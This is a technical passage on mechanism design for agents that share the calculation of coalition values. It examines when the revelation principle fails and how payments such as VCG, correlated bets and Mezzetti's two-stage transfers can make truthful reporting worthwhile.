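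In other cases it is easy. Suppose all three agents in the two-type example know what {2,3} is worth, and agent 2 chooses a partner. Agent 2 earns 4.5 with agent 1. With agent 3, it earns 5.5 if {2,3} is worth 10 and 4 if {2,3} is worth 7. Agent 2 therefore always chooses the pair that belongs to the best structure. There is no bad equilibrium, and nobody has to report a value.

Maskin also showed that monotonicity is sufficient with three or more agents if the goal satisfies a second condition, "no veto power", which requires an outcome to be acceptable if all agents but one rank it first or joint first. His proof of this result was incomplete, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Williams (1986), Repullo (1987) and Saijo (1988) with complete proofs.

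Postlewaite and Schmeidler (1986), Jackson (1991) and others extended the theory to agents with private information. One application is the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher. When values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, one equilibrium captures 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade, the most any mechanism can achieve. But the auction has infinitely many other equilibria, and the worst produce no gains. Palfrey and Srivastava (1991) showed how to modify the auction so that every equilibrium is as efficient as the incentive constraints allow.

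Full implementation is subject to the same constraints, because each equilibrium has a truthful equivalent that must satisfy them. If only agent 1 knows the value of {2,3}, the limit of 9 or $8+3p$ still applies.

### From a direct mechanism to a usable one

The Academy points out that economists do not intend direct mechanisms to describe real institutions. They solve the problem for direct mechanisms and then look for a more familiar procedure with the same outcomes. For example, Myerson used direct mechanisms to find the auction that gives a seller the highest expected revenue. If the bidders' values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 100, an ordinary auction with a minimum price of 50 achieves this revenue for any number of bidders.

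No such simple procedure is known for shared calculation, and even writing down the direct mechanism can take a lot of work. Under the 2005 version of DCVC, agent 1 calculates three values in the running example. If each value could be any of ten numbers, agent 1 would have 1,000 possible types and 999,000 incentive constraints. With 25 agents, each would calculate about 1.3 million values. The mediator in the proof also has to know the prior and the old equilibrium strategies, receive every report, and do all the resulting calculations. The proof also assumes that each agent already knows its type when the mediator asks for it, but an agent that shares the calculation must first decide how much of its type to work out.

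## When does the revelation principle fail for agents that must calculate and communicate?

The proof of the revelation principle relies on assumptions that often fail when agents share a calculation. It assumes that an agent of any type can claim to be any other type, and can do so without effort or penalty. It also assumes that agents know their own types from the start and can work out their best reports effortlessly. Finally, it assumes that they send complete reports to a mediator that has unlimited computing power and keeps its promises. If one of these assumptions fails, a mechanism in which agents lie may do better than every truthful one, or the truthful equivalent may need too much computation or communication to be practical.

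### When some lies are impossible

An agent may be unable to tell a particular lie because the others would detect it. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents whose possible messages depend on their true type, and worked out when the revelation principle still holds. Without payments, it holds if the possible lies meet the nested range condition, which Kephart (2017) restates in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*. The condition requires that if type $a$ can claim to be $b$, and $b$ can claim to be $c$, then $a$ can also claim to be $c$.

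Suppose that only agent 1 knows whether {2,3} is worth 4, 7 or 10, and that all other values in the running example are public. The other agents can't repeat the calculation, but they have a quick check that exposes any error greater than 3. Agent 1 can therefore report 7 when the truth is 10 and 4 when the truth is 7, but not 4 when the truth is 10, which violates the nested range condition.

The agents should form {2,3} if it is worth 10, and {1,2} otherwise. No truthful mechanism without payments can achieve this. It would have to form {1,2} after a report of 7, and agent 1 would then report 7 when the truth was 10. But the agents can achieve it by forming {1,2} only if agent 1 reports 4:

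| True value of {2,3} | Lowest report that passes the check | Structure that forms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | {1},{2,3} | 11 |
| 7 | 4 | {3},{1,2} | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | {3},{1,2} | 9 |

Agent 1 lies when the value is 7, and the best structure forms in every case.

A method that Kephart traces to Bull and Watson (2007) and Deneckere and Severinov (2008) makes agent 1 honest again. The agent first states its type, which nobody checks, and the centre then asks for the evidence that this type would have given in the original mechanism. Here, agent 1 would tell the centre that the value is 7, and the centre would ask it to submit a 4 for checking. Strausz (2016) treats the evidence as part of the outcome, so that the revelation principle holds in its usual form. Kephart objects that this does little to help a designer, who still has to work out which evidence to request from each type. In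 *Alternatives to truthfulness are hard to recognize*, Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) showed that when some lies are impossible, it can be NP-hard even to decide whether any mechanism achieves a given goal.

The most natural evidence for a coalition's value is a plan, such as a set of delivery routes. If agents must show a plan, they can still understate the value by concealing a better one, but they cannot overstate it. The remaining lies meet the nested range condition, because if agents can report 10 as 7 and 7 as 4, they can also report 10 as 4.

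The revelation principle therefore holds, but it doesn't help much against agent 1. In the two-type example, where {2,3} is worth 10 with probability $p$ and 7 otherwise, asking for a plan only stops agent 1 from reporting 10 when the truth is 7, which it had no incentive to do. Without payments, the highest expected total is still the larger of 9 and $8+3p$. To stop agent 1 from reporting 7 when the truth is 10, the mechanism would have to make it prove that no plan earns more than 7, and for a hard routing problem such a proof can be far longer than the plan.

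### When lying has a cost

More often, a lie is possible but expensive. An agent might have to invent a convincing plan, or risk its reputation. Kephart writes $c(a,b)$ for the cost to type $a$ of claiming to be type $b$. Honesty costs nothing, and an impossible lie has an infinite cost. The thesis and a later article of the same title by Kephart and Conitzer (2021) give necessary and sufficient conditions for the revelation principle to hold. The conditions depend on whether the truthful mechanism may use different payments from the original one, and whether it may leave the agents with different final payoffs. They must hold for all types $a$ and $b$ that differ, and for every report $x$:

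| | Payoffs may change | Payoffs must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Payments may change | $c(a,x) \le c(a,b) + c(b,x)$, unless no chain of possible lies leads from $b$ to $a$ | $c(a,x) \le c(a,b) + c(b,x)$ |
| Payments must stay the same | If $b$ can report $x$, then $c(a,b) \ge c(a,x)$ | Every lie is free or impossible, and the nested range condition holds |

The inequality in the top row requires that one big lie cost no more than two smaller lies that add up to it. Suppose that type $b$ used to report $x$. The truthful mechanism gives $b$ the same outcome for an honest report, and pays it $c(b,x)$ less because it no longer has to lie. Type $a$ can now get that outcome by claiming to be $b$, which costs it $c(a,b)$ plus the reduction of $c(b,x)$. In the old mechanism, $a$ chose not to get the same outcome for $c(a,x)$, which was no more expensive, so it gains nothing by claiming to be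 $b$ now.

A fixed cost for any lie satisfies both conditions in the left-hand column. A cost proportional to the size of the error satisfies the inequality in the top row, so the revelation principle holds if the designer can adjust the payments but may fail otherwise.

If the cost grows faster than the error, even the top row's inequality fails. Suppose agent 1 can understate the value of {2,3} by 3 at a cost of 0.5, or by 6 at a cost of 3, and gains 2.5 from being in {1,2} instead of alone. If the agents form {1,2} only after a report of 4, agent 1 will report 4 when the truth is 7, but not when the truth is 10, because the cost of 3 would exceed the gain. The best structure again forms in every case, although agent 1 wastes 0.5 when the truth is 7. Kephart has a similar example about a seller who can dye rotten produce to look decent or, at greater expense, fresh. The buyer does best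 to accept only produce that looks fresh, so a seller of decent produce dyes it to look fresh.

These conditions guarantee that the revelation principle holds for every possible goal and every set of payoffs, but the principle can also hold in particular cases where the conditions fail. In the example with agent 1, a payment of 2 for reporting 10 would be enough to make honesty an equilibrium.

*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) shows that Myerson's more general revelation principle from 1982 covers both evidence and lying costs. The mechanism recommends a message for each type to send, not necessarily a truthful one, and then bases its decision on the message it receives.

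Among agents that share a calculation, the penalty for lying probably grows faster than the size of the lie, since a small understatement looks like an honest mistake and a large one looks deliberate. A designer who knew these penalties could allow for a predictable amount of lying, as in the rule that agent 1 must report 4. But the penalties depend on what the other agents notice and how they react, which a designer is unlikely to know precisely.

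### When computing power is limited

In *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, Conitzer (2006) shows that a mechanism that gives an agent an incentive to lie can do better than the best truthful one because lying well is hard, a result first published with Sandholm in 2004. It can be illustrated by choosing $k$ people from a larger group in which some know each other. Agent 1 may have a favourite selection, which is worth 4 to it if the people in it are all strangers and 3 if not. Any other selection of strangers is worth 1 to agent 1, and the rest are worth nothing. Agent 2, which reports nothing, gets 2 from any selection that includes two people who know each other and 0 from a selection of strangers.

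The best truthful mechanism gives agent 1 its favourite. If agent 1 has no favourite, the centre must look for a selection of strangers and choose it if there is one, because agent 1 could otherwise find one and claim it as its favourite. The total payoff is then 1. Finding such a selection is NP-complete.

Suppose that, when agent 1 reports no favourite, the centre instead picks any selection with two acquaintances in it, which is easy to find. Agent 1 can now gain by finding a selection of strangers and naming it as its favourite, so the centre has left the hard problem to agent 1. The total is 1 if agent 1 succeeds, as under the truthful mechanism, and 2 if it fails, so the agents as a group are better off if agent 1 cannot solve the problem.

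The result covers mechanisms without payments or random choices, and Conitzer leaves open whether it extends to others. It also depends on two assumptions about hardness. The centre's task is hard only if P ≠ NP, the standard but unproved assumption that no method solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. For the total to rise, agent 1 must also fail to solve the particular problem it faces, which P ≠ NP does not guarantee, since many individual cases of an NP-complete problem are easy. Conitzer's thesis also contains an impossibility result suggesting that voting rules cannot be hard to manipulate in most cases. By contrast, the conditions of Green and Laffont and of Kephart do not depend on any assumption about hardness.

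For shared calculation, this kind of protection looks weak. In the three-agent example, agent 1 can report 0 for {2,3}. With more agents, a careless lie can backfire by letting another rival coalition form, so a liar may want to run the structure search on its false values first. But judging by its rate of growth, SEFAR would need only about three and a half minutes in the worst case, even for 25 agents. A liar would have more trouble obtaining the values the other agents calculated.

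### When agents must pay to learn their types

*Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* (Larson and Sandholm, 2004) studies "deliberative" agents, which have to calculate or gather information to find out what they want. For example, a delivery company bidding for an extra job may have to solve two NP-complete routing problems, one with the job and one without, to know what the job is worth. It might receive its orders on Friday evening and need its routes by Monday morning.

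A revelation principle for such agents is easy to prove if an agent's type includes everything it would use in the calculation, namely its algorithms, problem data, computing costs and expectations about what more computing would achieve. Each agent reports all of this to the centre, which does the agent's calculations and charges the agent for them. Larson and Sandholm call this impractical, because the centre would need enough computing power to do everyone's work.

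Mechanism designers would like three properties: the centre leaves the calculations to the agents, agents have no reason to calculate one another's values, and agents have no reason to mislead others about their own. In *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm (2005) prove that no mechanism that responds to every agent's actions has all three properties for every possible set of agents. The proof assumes that agents care only about their own values and payments. It relies on agents having different computing costs and needs no assumption about NP-hardness.

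An auction shows how the conflict arises. A delivery contract is worth 100 or 20 to agent 1 and 60 or 10 to agent 2, all equally likely. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is best for an agent that knows its value. Agent 1 can calculate its own value at almost no cost. Agent 2 pays 8 to calculate its own value, and without this calculation it has no routes and cannot use the contract. It can find out agent 1's value at a cost of 1.

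| What agent 2 calculates | Its expected profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Its own value | 2 |
| Agent 1's value, then its own only if agent 1's is 20 | 5 |

Agent 2 therefore calculates its rival's value first. The auctioneer could spare agent 2 this step by asking agent 1 for its value and announcing the answer. But if agent 1's value were 20, it would then claim 100 to stop agent 2 from calculating. Agent 1 would win the contract and pay nothing, for a profit of 20. If it reported honestly, its expected profit would be only 5.

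In shared calculation, agents are supposed to calculate values that matter to others. Larson and Sandholm suggest in their 2005 paper that agents with cheap computing power could serve as experts for the rest, but would need incentives to solve the right problems and share the answers. Their earlier paper, *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000), presents a model even closer to coalition formation. Two agents can each work on their own problem, the other's problem or a joint one, and must decide by a deadline whether to adopt the joint solution and how to divide its value.

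Calculation costs have a drastic effect on agent 1's incentives in the two-type example. Let $U(10)$ and $U(7)$ again be its expected payoffs from the two reports, and let $c$ be the cost of calculating the value of {2,3}. Agent 1 could skip the calculation and send whichever report pays more. It will therefore calculate the value and report it honestly only if

$$p\,U(10) + (1-p)\,U(7) - c \ge \max\big(U(10),\,U(7)\big).$$

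An average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers, so this is impossible for any positive $c$. When calculation was free, the incentive constraints could at least make agent 1 indifferent between honesty and lying, so it had no reason to lie. With a positive $c$, even the truthful equivalent from the previous section fails, because its mediator enters 7 whatever agent 1 reports, so agent 1 has no reason to find out the true value first.

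Payments that depend only on agent 1's own report would not help, because they become part of $U(10)$ and $U(7)$. Agent 1 will do the work only if its payoff depends on whether its report is right. The mechanism therefore needs other evidence about {2,3}, such as a second calculation or the coalition's actual earnings.

Because calculation uses resources, the timing of questions also matters. Suppose that {1,2} is worth 12 or 8 and {2,3} is worth 10 or 7, with equal probabilities. If {1,2} is worth 12, it belongs to the best structure whatever {2,3} is worth. The agents can therefore calculate the value of {1,2} first and skip {2,3} half the time. They always find the best structure, with an average of 1.5 calculations. A direct mechanism that collects all reports at once needs both calculations every time to guarantee the same result, even if everyone is honest.

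Celis, Karlin and colleagues (2012) argue in *Approximately Revenue-Maximizing Auctions for Deliberative Agents* that the standard revelation principle fails for deliberative agents because an agent may want to see what others do before working out its own value. In a rising-price auction, for instance, a bidder may want to see how many rivals drop out first.

The mechanism can even determine whether an agent learns its type. In an example from the same paper, a buyer thinks a used car is worth between $5,000 and $10,000, with every value equally likely. At a price of $8,000, the buyer would not buy the car unseen but should pay up to $400 for an inspection that reveals its exact value. At $5,500, the buyer would buy it unseen, and the inspection is worth only $25.

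*Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values* (Thompson and Leyton-Brown, 2011) recovers a version of the revelation principle by allowing several rounds. In a "dynamically direct" mechanism, the centre asks an agent to do a particular calculation and report the result, and can use the answer to decide what to ask next. An agent is truthful if it does every calculation the centre requests and reports the results honestly. Any outcome that a mechanism achieves in dominant strategies can also be achieved by a truthful mechanism of this kind. In the proof, each agent reports to a proxy that plays the agent's strategy from the original mechanism and asks the agent to do a calculation whenever that strategy requires one.

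Thompson and Leyton-Brown admit that such mechanisms are impractical, because the centre has to know how each agent calculates and what the calculation costs. They value the mechanisms as a tool for proving what is possible. For example, Celis and colleagues use them to show that in a single-item auction, every dominant-strategy mechanism for deliberative agents is equivalent to a series of take-it-or-leave-it offers. Both papers assume that agents can learn only about their own values, so this equivalence does not carry over to shared calculation. The proxy argument does not seem to depend on that assumption.

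### When full reports go to a trusted centre

With 25 agents, each agent's type contains about 1.34 million coalition values. At eight bytes per value, each type takes up about 11 megabytes and all of them together take up 268 megabytes, which is not much for a modern network. With 40 agents, each type would contain about 27 billion values, and all of them together would take up 8.8 terabytes. *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation* lists the difficulty of communicating or calculating large types among the main weaknesses of direct mechanisms, and looks for auctions that require less information from agents.

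Agents using DCVC already have to send their values to whoever runs the structure search, so a direct mechanism need not add to the traffic. But an indirect mechanism could reduce that traffic. When all three agents in the two-type example know what {2,3} is worth, agent 2 need only name a partner. In larger problems, each agent could first send only the highest value in its share for each coalition size, which is at most 25 numbers per agent when there are 25 agents. The IP algorithm could use these maxima to discard many patterns, and the centre could then ask for more values only where it needed them. However, the agents would learn something about the earlier answers from each further question, which could give them new reasons to lie.

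A direct mechanism also needs a central organiser, which Rahwan and Jennings wanted to remove, and the agents have to trust that organiser with all their reports. A later section covers whether agents can run a truthful mechanism without one.

The revelation principle also requires the mediator to keep its promises. In the truthful equivalent of agent 1's lie, the mediator promises to enter 7 even if agent 1 reports 10. But once a mediator that wants the highest total learns that {2,3} is worth 10, it will want to break this promise, because doing so would raise the total from 9 to 11. If agent 1 expects the mediator to break its promise, it will report 7 again. The original mechanism did not have this problem because the mediator never learned the true value. Wu, reviewing criticisms of the revelation principle, credits Bester and Strausz with the point that it may fail when a designer cannot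 fully commit to the rules.

The revelation principle can also fail when designers compete, for which Wu cites Epstein and Peters. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) studies competing designers who can privately tell different agents different things about how their mechanisms work. This could matter for coalition formation if a group that wanted to break away had its own organiser.

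### What survives for shared calculation

The revelation principle can still rule out mechanisms. The limit on the expected total in the two-type example holds as long as there are no payments and agent 1 can lie freely. The limit does not rise if calculating the value lowers agent 1's payoff, because agent 1 then has no reason to learn the value. A centre that cannot keep its promises does no better, since a trustworthy one could promise to act in the same way. The agents can exceed the limit if a check exposes some understatements, or if lying lowers agent 1's payoff enough. They could also exceed it if agent 1 were unable to work out how to lie, but its lie is simple enough to work out.

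A weaker form of the principle is still useful as a guide to design. The designer can focus on mechanisms in which the centre asks each agent for particular calculations, possibly in stages, and look for rules that give agents no reason to skip the work or misreport the results. The calculation shares in DCVC and DCG are already requests of this kind, but agents receive them all at once and have no incentive to carry them out.

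## Which payments make truthful reports worthwhile?

A mechanism can cancel the gain from a lie with transfers, which are payments to or from the agents. If agents report only their own payoffs, one general method makes honesty the best choice whatever the others do. Agent 1's report about the coalition {2,3} is harder because it concerns the payoffs of agents 2 and 3. Payments can still motivate an honest report, but the designer must either know the agents' payoffs or beliefs precisely or be able to wait until the coalitions have earned their money.

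### When agents report only their own payoffs

Suppose for now that each agent knows what it would earn in each coalition structure and has no information about anyone else's earnings. Economists call this the private-values case. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which grew out of papers by Vickrey (1961), Clarke (1971) and Groves (1973), asks every agent for these payoffs and chooses the structure $S^*$ with the highest reported total. If $r_j(S)$ is the payoff that agent $j$ reports for structure $S$, agent $i$ then pays

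$$\max_S \sum_{j\ne i} r_j(S) - \sum_{j\ne i} r_j(S^*).$$

The first term is the most that the others could earn if the centre ignored agent $i$'s wishes. The second is what they earn in the chosen structure. Agent $i$ therefore pays for whatever its report costs the others. In the running example, the payments are as follows:

| Agent | Best total for the others | Others' total in {1},{2,3} | Payment | Payoff after payment |
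|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, in {1},{2,3} | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6, in {2},{1,3} | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8, in {3},{1,2} | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The best structure forms, but 2 of the 11 it earns leaves the group.

To see why honesty is a dominant strategy, let $u_i(S)$ be agent $i$'s true payoff. After its payment, the agent has

$$u_i(S^*) + \sum_{j\ne i} r_j(S^*) - \max_S \sum_{j\ne i} r_j(S).$$

Agent $i$'s report has no effect on the last term, so the agent wants the structure that maximises the sum of the first two. The centre picks the structure that maximises $r_i(S) + \sum_{j\ne i} r_j(S)$. If the agent reports $r_i = u_i$, the two sums are equal, so the centre picks the structure the agent wants. This holds whether or not the others are honest. It also holds if the last term is replaced by any other amount that agent $i$ cannot influence, as Groves's general version allows.

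Suppose agent 1 claims that it would earn 6 in {1,2} when it would really earn 3.5. The structure {3},{1,2} then appears to be worth 11.5, so it forms. Agent 1 earns 2.5 more than it would alone, but the others' total falls from 10 to 5.5, so agent 1 must pay 4.5. It ends up with −1 instead of 1. Its loss of 2 equals the fall in the group's total earnings.

Under the equal-gain split, every agent ends up with at least its solo value, so none would rather stay out. After paying, agent $i$ has the highest possible total minus the others' total in the structure that is best for them. This is at least as much as agent $i$ would earn in that structure. Agent $i$ would earn at least its solo value there, for much the same reason as in the structure with the highest total.

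A practical drawback is that an agent must know its payoff in every coalition it could join. With 25 agents, each would have to calculate 16,777,216 values, the duplicated work that DCVC avoids.

### Keeping the money in the group

The agents cannot simply share out the 2 that VCG collects, because if each received a third, agent 1 could raise its refund by exaggerating its payoffs in structures it does not expect to form. Suppose it reports 5.9 instead of 3 for {1,3}, and 5.4 instead of 3.5 for {1,2}. Both structures then appear to be worth 10.9, less than the 11 for {1},{2,3}, which still forms. But agents 2 and 3 now pay 3.4 each, and agent 1's refund rises from 0.67 to 2.27.

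A better payment formula will not fully solve this problem. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2007) cite a theorem by Roberts (1979) that, if agents' payoffs are unrestricted, VCG and its weighted versions are the only mechanisms in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy. To balance the budget, the designer usually has to settle for a mechanism in which honesty is an agent's best strategy on average.

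D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) and Arrow (1979) showed how to do this when the agents' types are independent. In their expected-externality mechanism, agent $i$ receives an amount $\xi_i(r_i)$, the total payoff the others can expect given agent $i$'s report, averaged over the others' possible types. The other agents provide the money in equal parts, so with $n$ agents the transfer to agent $i$ is

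$$\xi_i(r_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\xi_j(r_j).$$

These transfers always add up to zero. Agent $i$'s report affects only the first term and the choice of structure, so its expected payoff is the group's expected total minus an amount it cannot change. If the others are honest, it does best by giving the centre accurate information.

Some agents may prefer not to take part in the expected-externality mechanism. In Myerson's trading example, a buyer with the lower value of 20 expects to lose 45, while a seller with the higher value of 80 expects to gain 30. A fixed payment from the seller would not persuade the buyer to join, because the buyer would want at least 45 and the seller would pay no more than 30. Efficient trade, a balanced budget and voluntary participation are incompatible here, as Myerson's solution had already implied. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*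 (Figueroa, 2026) extends the problem to two traders and two assets, and treats initial ownership and whether the assets complement each other as essential to such negotiations.

An agent that refuses to join a coalition normally has to work alone, so participation may be easier to secure than in a trade. But a coalition of companies cannot depend on a member accepting an expected loss, and an agent that has already calculated its values can tell whether it will lose.

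### When agent 1 reports what agents 2 and 3 would earn

In the two-type example, only agent 1 knows whether {2,3} is worth 10 (with probability $p$) or 7. A designer might try to apply VCG by treating agent 1's report as information about agents 2 and 3. Agents 2 and 3 would together earn 5.5 if {1,2} formed, so the mechanism could pay agent 1 whatever they earn above that.

If the mechanism calculates this amount from agent 1's own report, it rewards overstatement. An honest report of 10 brings agent 1 a payment of 4.5, while a report of 20 brings 14.5, and the payment has no upper limit. Even when {2,3} is really worth 7, agent 1 would rather report 10 and receive 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 than report 7 and earn 3.5 in {1,2}.

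The payment formula from the private-values case causes the opposite problem. Agent 1's report about {2,3} now enters the first term too, so a lower report makes agent 1 appear to harm the others less by joining {1,2}. If agent 1 reports 5, it pays only 0.17 and keeps 3.33. The proof that VCG is truthful fails in both versions because agent 1's report changes a sum that the proof assumes agent 1 cannot influence.

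The incentive constraints require a payment that makes agent 1 indifferent between its two reports. Agent 1 gives up 2.5 by staying out of {1,2}, so the mechanism must pay it exactly 2.5 more for a report of 10 than for a report of 7. The same reasoning applies to any agent whose type is independent of the others' types. If part of such an agent's information affects only other agents' payoffs, a truthful mechanism must give it the same expected payoff whatever it reports about that part.

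When {2,3} is worth 10, agents 2 and 3 together earn 4.5 more in that coalition than they would if {1,2} formed. They can pay agent 1 the 2.5 it loses and still be 2 better off. Agent 3 could pay the whole amount and keep a gain of 1. With this payment, the best structure forms in both cases, the budget balances, and the expected total is 9 + 2$p$. Without payments, no mechanism could achieve an expected total above the larger of 9 and 8 + 3$p$.

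But a payment of 2.5 only makes agent 1 indifferent between honesty and lying, and a small error in the payment gives it a reason to lie. If the payment is 2.4, agent 1 always reports 7, and if it is 2.6, agent 1 always reports 10. Misjudging the value of {1,2} has the same effect. If that pair is really worth 8.2, agent 1 gives up 2.6 by staying out of it, so a payment of 2.5 is too small. Even when the payment is exactly right, an indifferent agent has no reason to spend resources on the calculation.

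### Why efficiency is usually impossible with independent types

To set the exact payment, the designer must also know what agent 1 gives up. Suppose agent 1 would earn either 3 or 4 in {1,2}, and only agent 1 knows which. It then gives up 2 or 3 if {2,3} forms. The agents should form {2,3} if it is worth 10, since the total is then 11 and the alternative is at most 9.5, and {1,2} if {2,3} is worth 7.

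No single payment makes truthful reports worthwhile for agent 1 both when it gives up 2 and when it gives up 3. If agent 1 gives up 3 when {2,3} forms, it will not report that {2,3} is worth 10 for a payment of less than 3. But if it gives up only 2, it would accept 3 to report 10 even when {2,3} is worth 7. With a payment between 2 and 3, agent 1 lets {2,3} form if it gives up 2 and prevents it if it gives up 3. The other agents then learn agent 1's preference from its report, but nothing about the value of {2,3}.

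Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved a general result of this kind. "Interdependent" means that one agent's information affects another agent's payoff. They assume that types are independent and can vary continuously. If an agent has information about an outcome that affects its own payoff, plus separate information that affects only others' payoffs, no mechanism can be both efficient and truthful, even if the budget doesn't have to balance.

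Jehiel and Moldovanu explain the proof in the 1999 version of their paper. Let $V(a,b)$ be the agent's expected payoff when it reports honestly, where $a$ is what it would earn from some outcome and $b$ matters only to others. A small rise in $a$ raises $V$ in proportion to the probability of that outcome. A change in $b$ does not change $V$, because the agent could always have reported a different $b$. So the effect of $a$ on $V$ cannot depend on $b$, and neither can the probability of the outcome. But an efficient mechanism has to change that probability when $b$ changes.

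The main theorem covers information that affects both the agent who holds it and the other agents. If an agent has several pieces of such information, their relative importance to that agent must match their relative importance to the whole group. Almost any change in the numbers breaks this condition, although it always holds when values are private or when information affects everyone equally.

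This matters for the rule that agents calculate only their own coalitions. Under DCG, agent 1 calculates the values of {1,3} and of the full group. It receives half of any increase in the value of {1,3} and a third of any increase in the value of the full group, although a one-unit increase in either raises the agents' combined total by one. Suppose the payments leave agent 1 indifferent between the structure containing {1,3} and the full group when their totals are equal. If both coalition values then rise by 6, the totals are still equal, but agent 1 gains 3 in {1,3} and only 2 in the full group. It would now lie to bring about {1,3} even if the full group's total were slightly higher.

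Jehiel and Moldovanu show that when only one number is unknown, efficient payments exist if the outcomes whose value to the agent rises most with that number are also those whose value to the group rises most. For example, suppose agent 3, rather than agent 1, calculates the value of {2,3} and pays agent 1 a fixed 2.5 if that coalition forms. When {2,3} is worth 10, agent 3 keeps 4.5 − 2.5 = 2, compared with 1 if it stays alone. When {2,3} is worth 7, agent 3 would keep only 0.5, so it prefers to stay alone and let {1,2} form. Agent 3 is indifferent when {2,3} is worth 8, which is also the value at which the two structures are equally good for the group.

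The transfer of 2.5 that leaves agent 1 indifferent therefore gives agent 3 a definite reason to be honest. If $p$ is 0.5, knowing the value raises agent 3's expected payoff from 1.25 to 1.5, so it would spend up to 0.25 on the calculation. This is a stronger argument for letting members do the calculating than those Riley and colleagues gave, though it applies only when payments are possible and the agent has little else to hide.

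### Using correlated information

Jehiel and Moldovanu's result does not cover correlated types. When an agent's beliefs depend on its information, a designer can offer it a bet that is attractive only if it tells the truth.

Suppose an outside consultant will publish a rough estimate of {2,3}, either "high" or "low", after the coalitions have formed. The estimate is right with probability 0.8, whether the true value is 10 or 7. Agent 1 receives 1 if its report agrees with the estimate and pays 4 if it does not. On average, this bet is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 to an honest agent and 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3 to a liar. Lying about a value of 10 gains agent 1 only 2.5 from joining {1,2}, which is less than the 3 it expects to lose on the bet, so it is better off telling the truth. The best structure then forms every time, and the average payment is zero.

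Cremer and McLean (1988) applied this idea to auctions in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*. They gave conditions under which a seller can use what bidders know about one another to earn as much, on average, as if it knew what each bidder would pay. Bidders then gain nothing from their private information. Agent 1 in the example also gains nothing from its private information, since it expects only its solo value of 1 when {2,3} is worth 10.

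For one agent and a signal that everyone sees later, the condition on beliefs can be stated using a table with a row for each of the agent's types and a column for each possible signal. Each cell gives the probability of that signal for that type. The usual condition requires that no row be a weighted combination of the others. Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo point out in *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation* that this requires at least as many signals as types. They relax the condition by also considering how the agent's valuation varies with its beliefs, which lets the seller offer different bets for different reports. For an agent that calculates 1.3 million coalition values, the signal would still have to be very informative.

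The main objection is that the bets can be huge and depend on knowing the agent's beliefs precisely. If the estimate is right with probability $m$, the difference between winning and losing the bet must be at least

$$\frac{2.5}{2m-1}.$$

This is about 4.2 when $m$ is 0.8 and 125 when it is 0.51. In the second case, an agent that thinks the true probability is 0.49 expects to lose 2.5 even if it is honest, so it will refuse to take part. Albert and colleagues report from their earlier work that even slight uncertainty about a bidder's beliefs can make the best auction no better than a take-it-or-leave-it price. An honest agent also sometimes loses the bet, and a small company may be unable to pay.

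Heifetz and Neeman (2006) raise a more basic objection in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*: the seller can take the whole surplus only if a bidder's beliefs reveal its preferences. In the earlier example, agent 1 may be a type that gives up 2 by staying out of {1,2} or a type that gives up 3. If both types expect the same estimate from the consultant, the designer cannot use a bet on the estimate to tell them apart. A large enough bet would still make both types honest about {2,3}, but the designer could not find out how much compensation each should receive.

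Correlation can also solve the budget problem in some cases. Kosenok and Severinov's *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem* (2004) finds that a designer can implement any decision rule with a nonnegative expected surplus, while balancing the budget and keeping participation voluntary, if the types satisfy Cremer and McLean's condition and a further one called identifiability. Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023) use correlated signals in the first of two stages to assign buyers to sellers when one assignment can harm the buyers and sellers in another, which ordinary VCG cannot handle.

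When agents share the calculation, the simplest source of correlation is a second agent that repeats the work, as in SICVC. Then $m$ is 1 and a penalty just above 2.5 is enough, although both agents may still lie.

### Paying after the coalitions have earned their money

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, noticed that the impossibility results quietly assume that agents cannot observe their own payoffs before the transfers take place. Without this assumption, an efficient mechanism exists even with independent types. It has two stages:

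1. The agents report their types, and the centre chooses the outcome that the reports imply is best.
2. The agents observe what they have earned and report it, and the centre then sets the transfers.

As in VCG, each agent receives the total of the others' payoffs, minus an amount that it cannot influence. But the centre now uses the payoffs they have reported after the event, so agent 1 cannot inflate its payment by exaggerating the value of {2,3}. Before subtracting the fixed amount, agent 1 compares these totals:

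| | {2,3} is worth 10 | {2,3} is worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| {2,3} forms | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| {1,2} forms | 3.5 + 5.5 = 9 | 3.5 + 5.5 = 9 |

If {2,3} is worth 10, agent 1 loses 2 by understating that value. The centre doesn't need to find out what {2,3} would have earned, because an agent that prevents the coalition from forming also gives up its own reward. Agent 1 also has a reason to do the calculation. If $p$ is 0.5, knowing the value raises its expected payoff by 0.5, the same amount the information is worth to the group.

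Suppose the fixed amount is 8. Agent 1 ends up with 3 when {2,3} is worth 10 and 1 when it is worth 7, and agents 2 and 3 have 8 between them in both cases. The budget balances because only one agent has private information. If all three agents calculated values and each needed such a reward, one extra unit of earnings would raise their combined payoffs by three units. The fixed amounts would have to cover the difference on average, but the group might still need outside money in a particular case.

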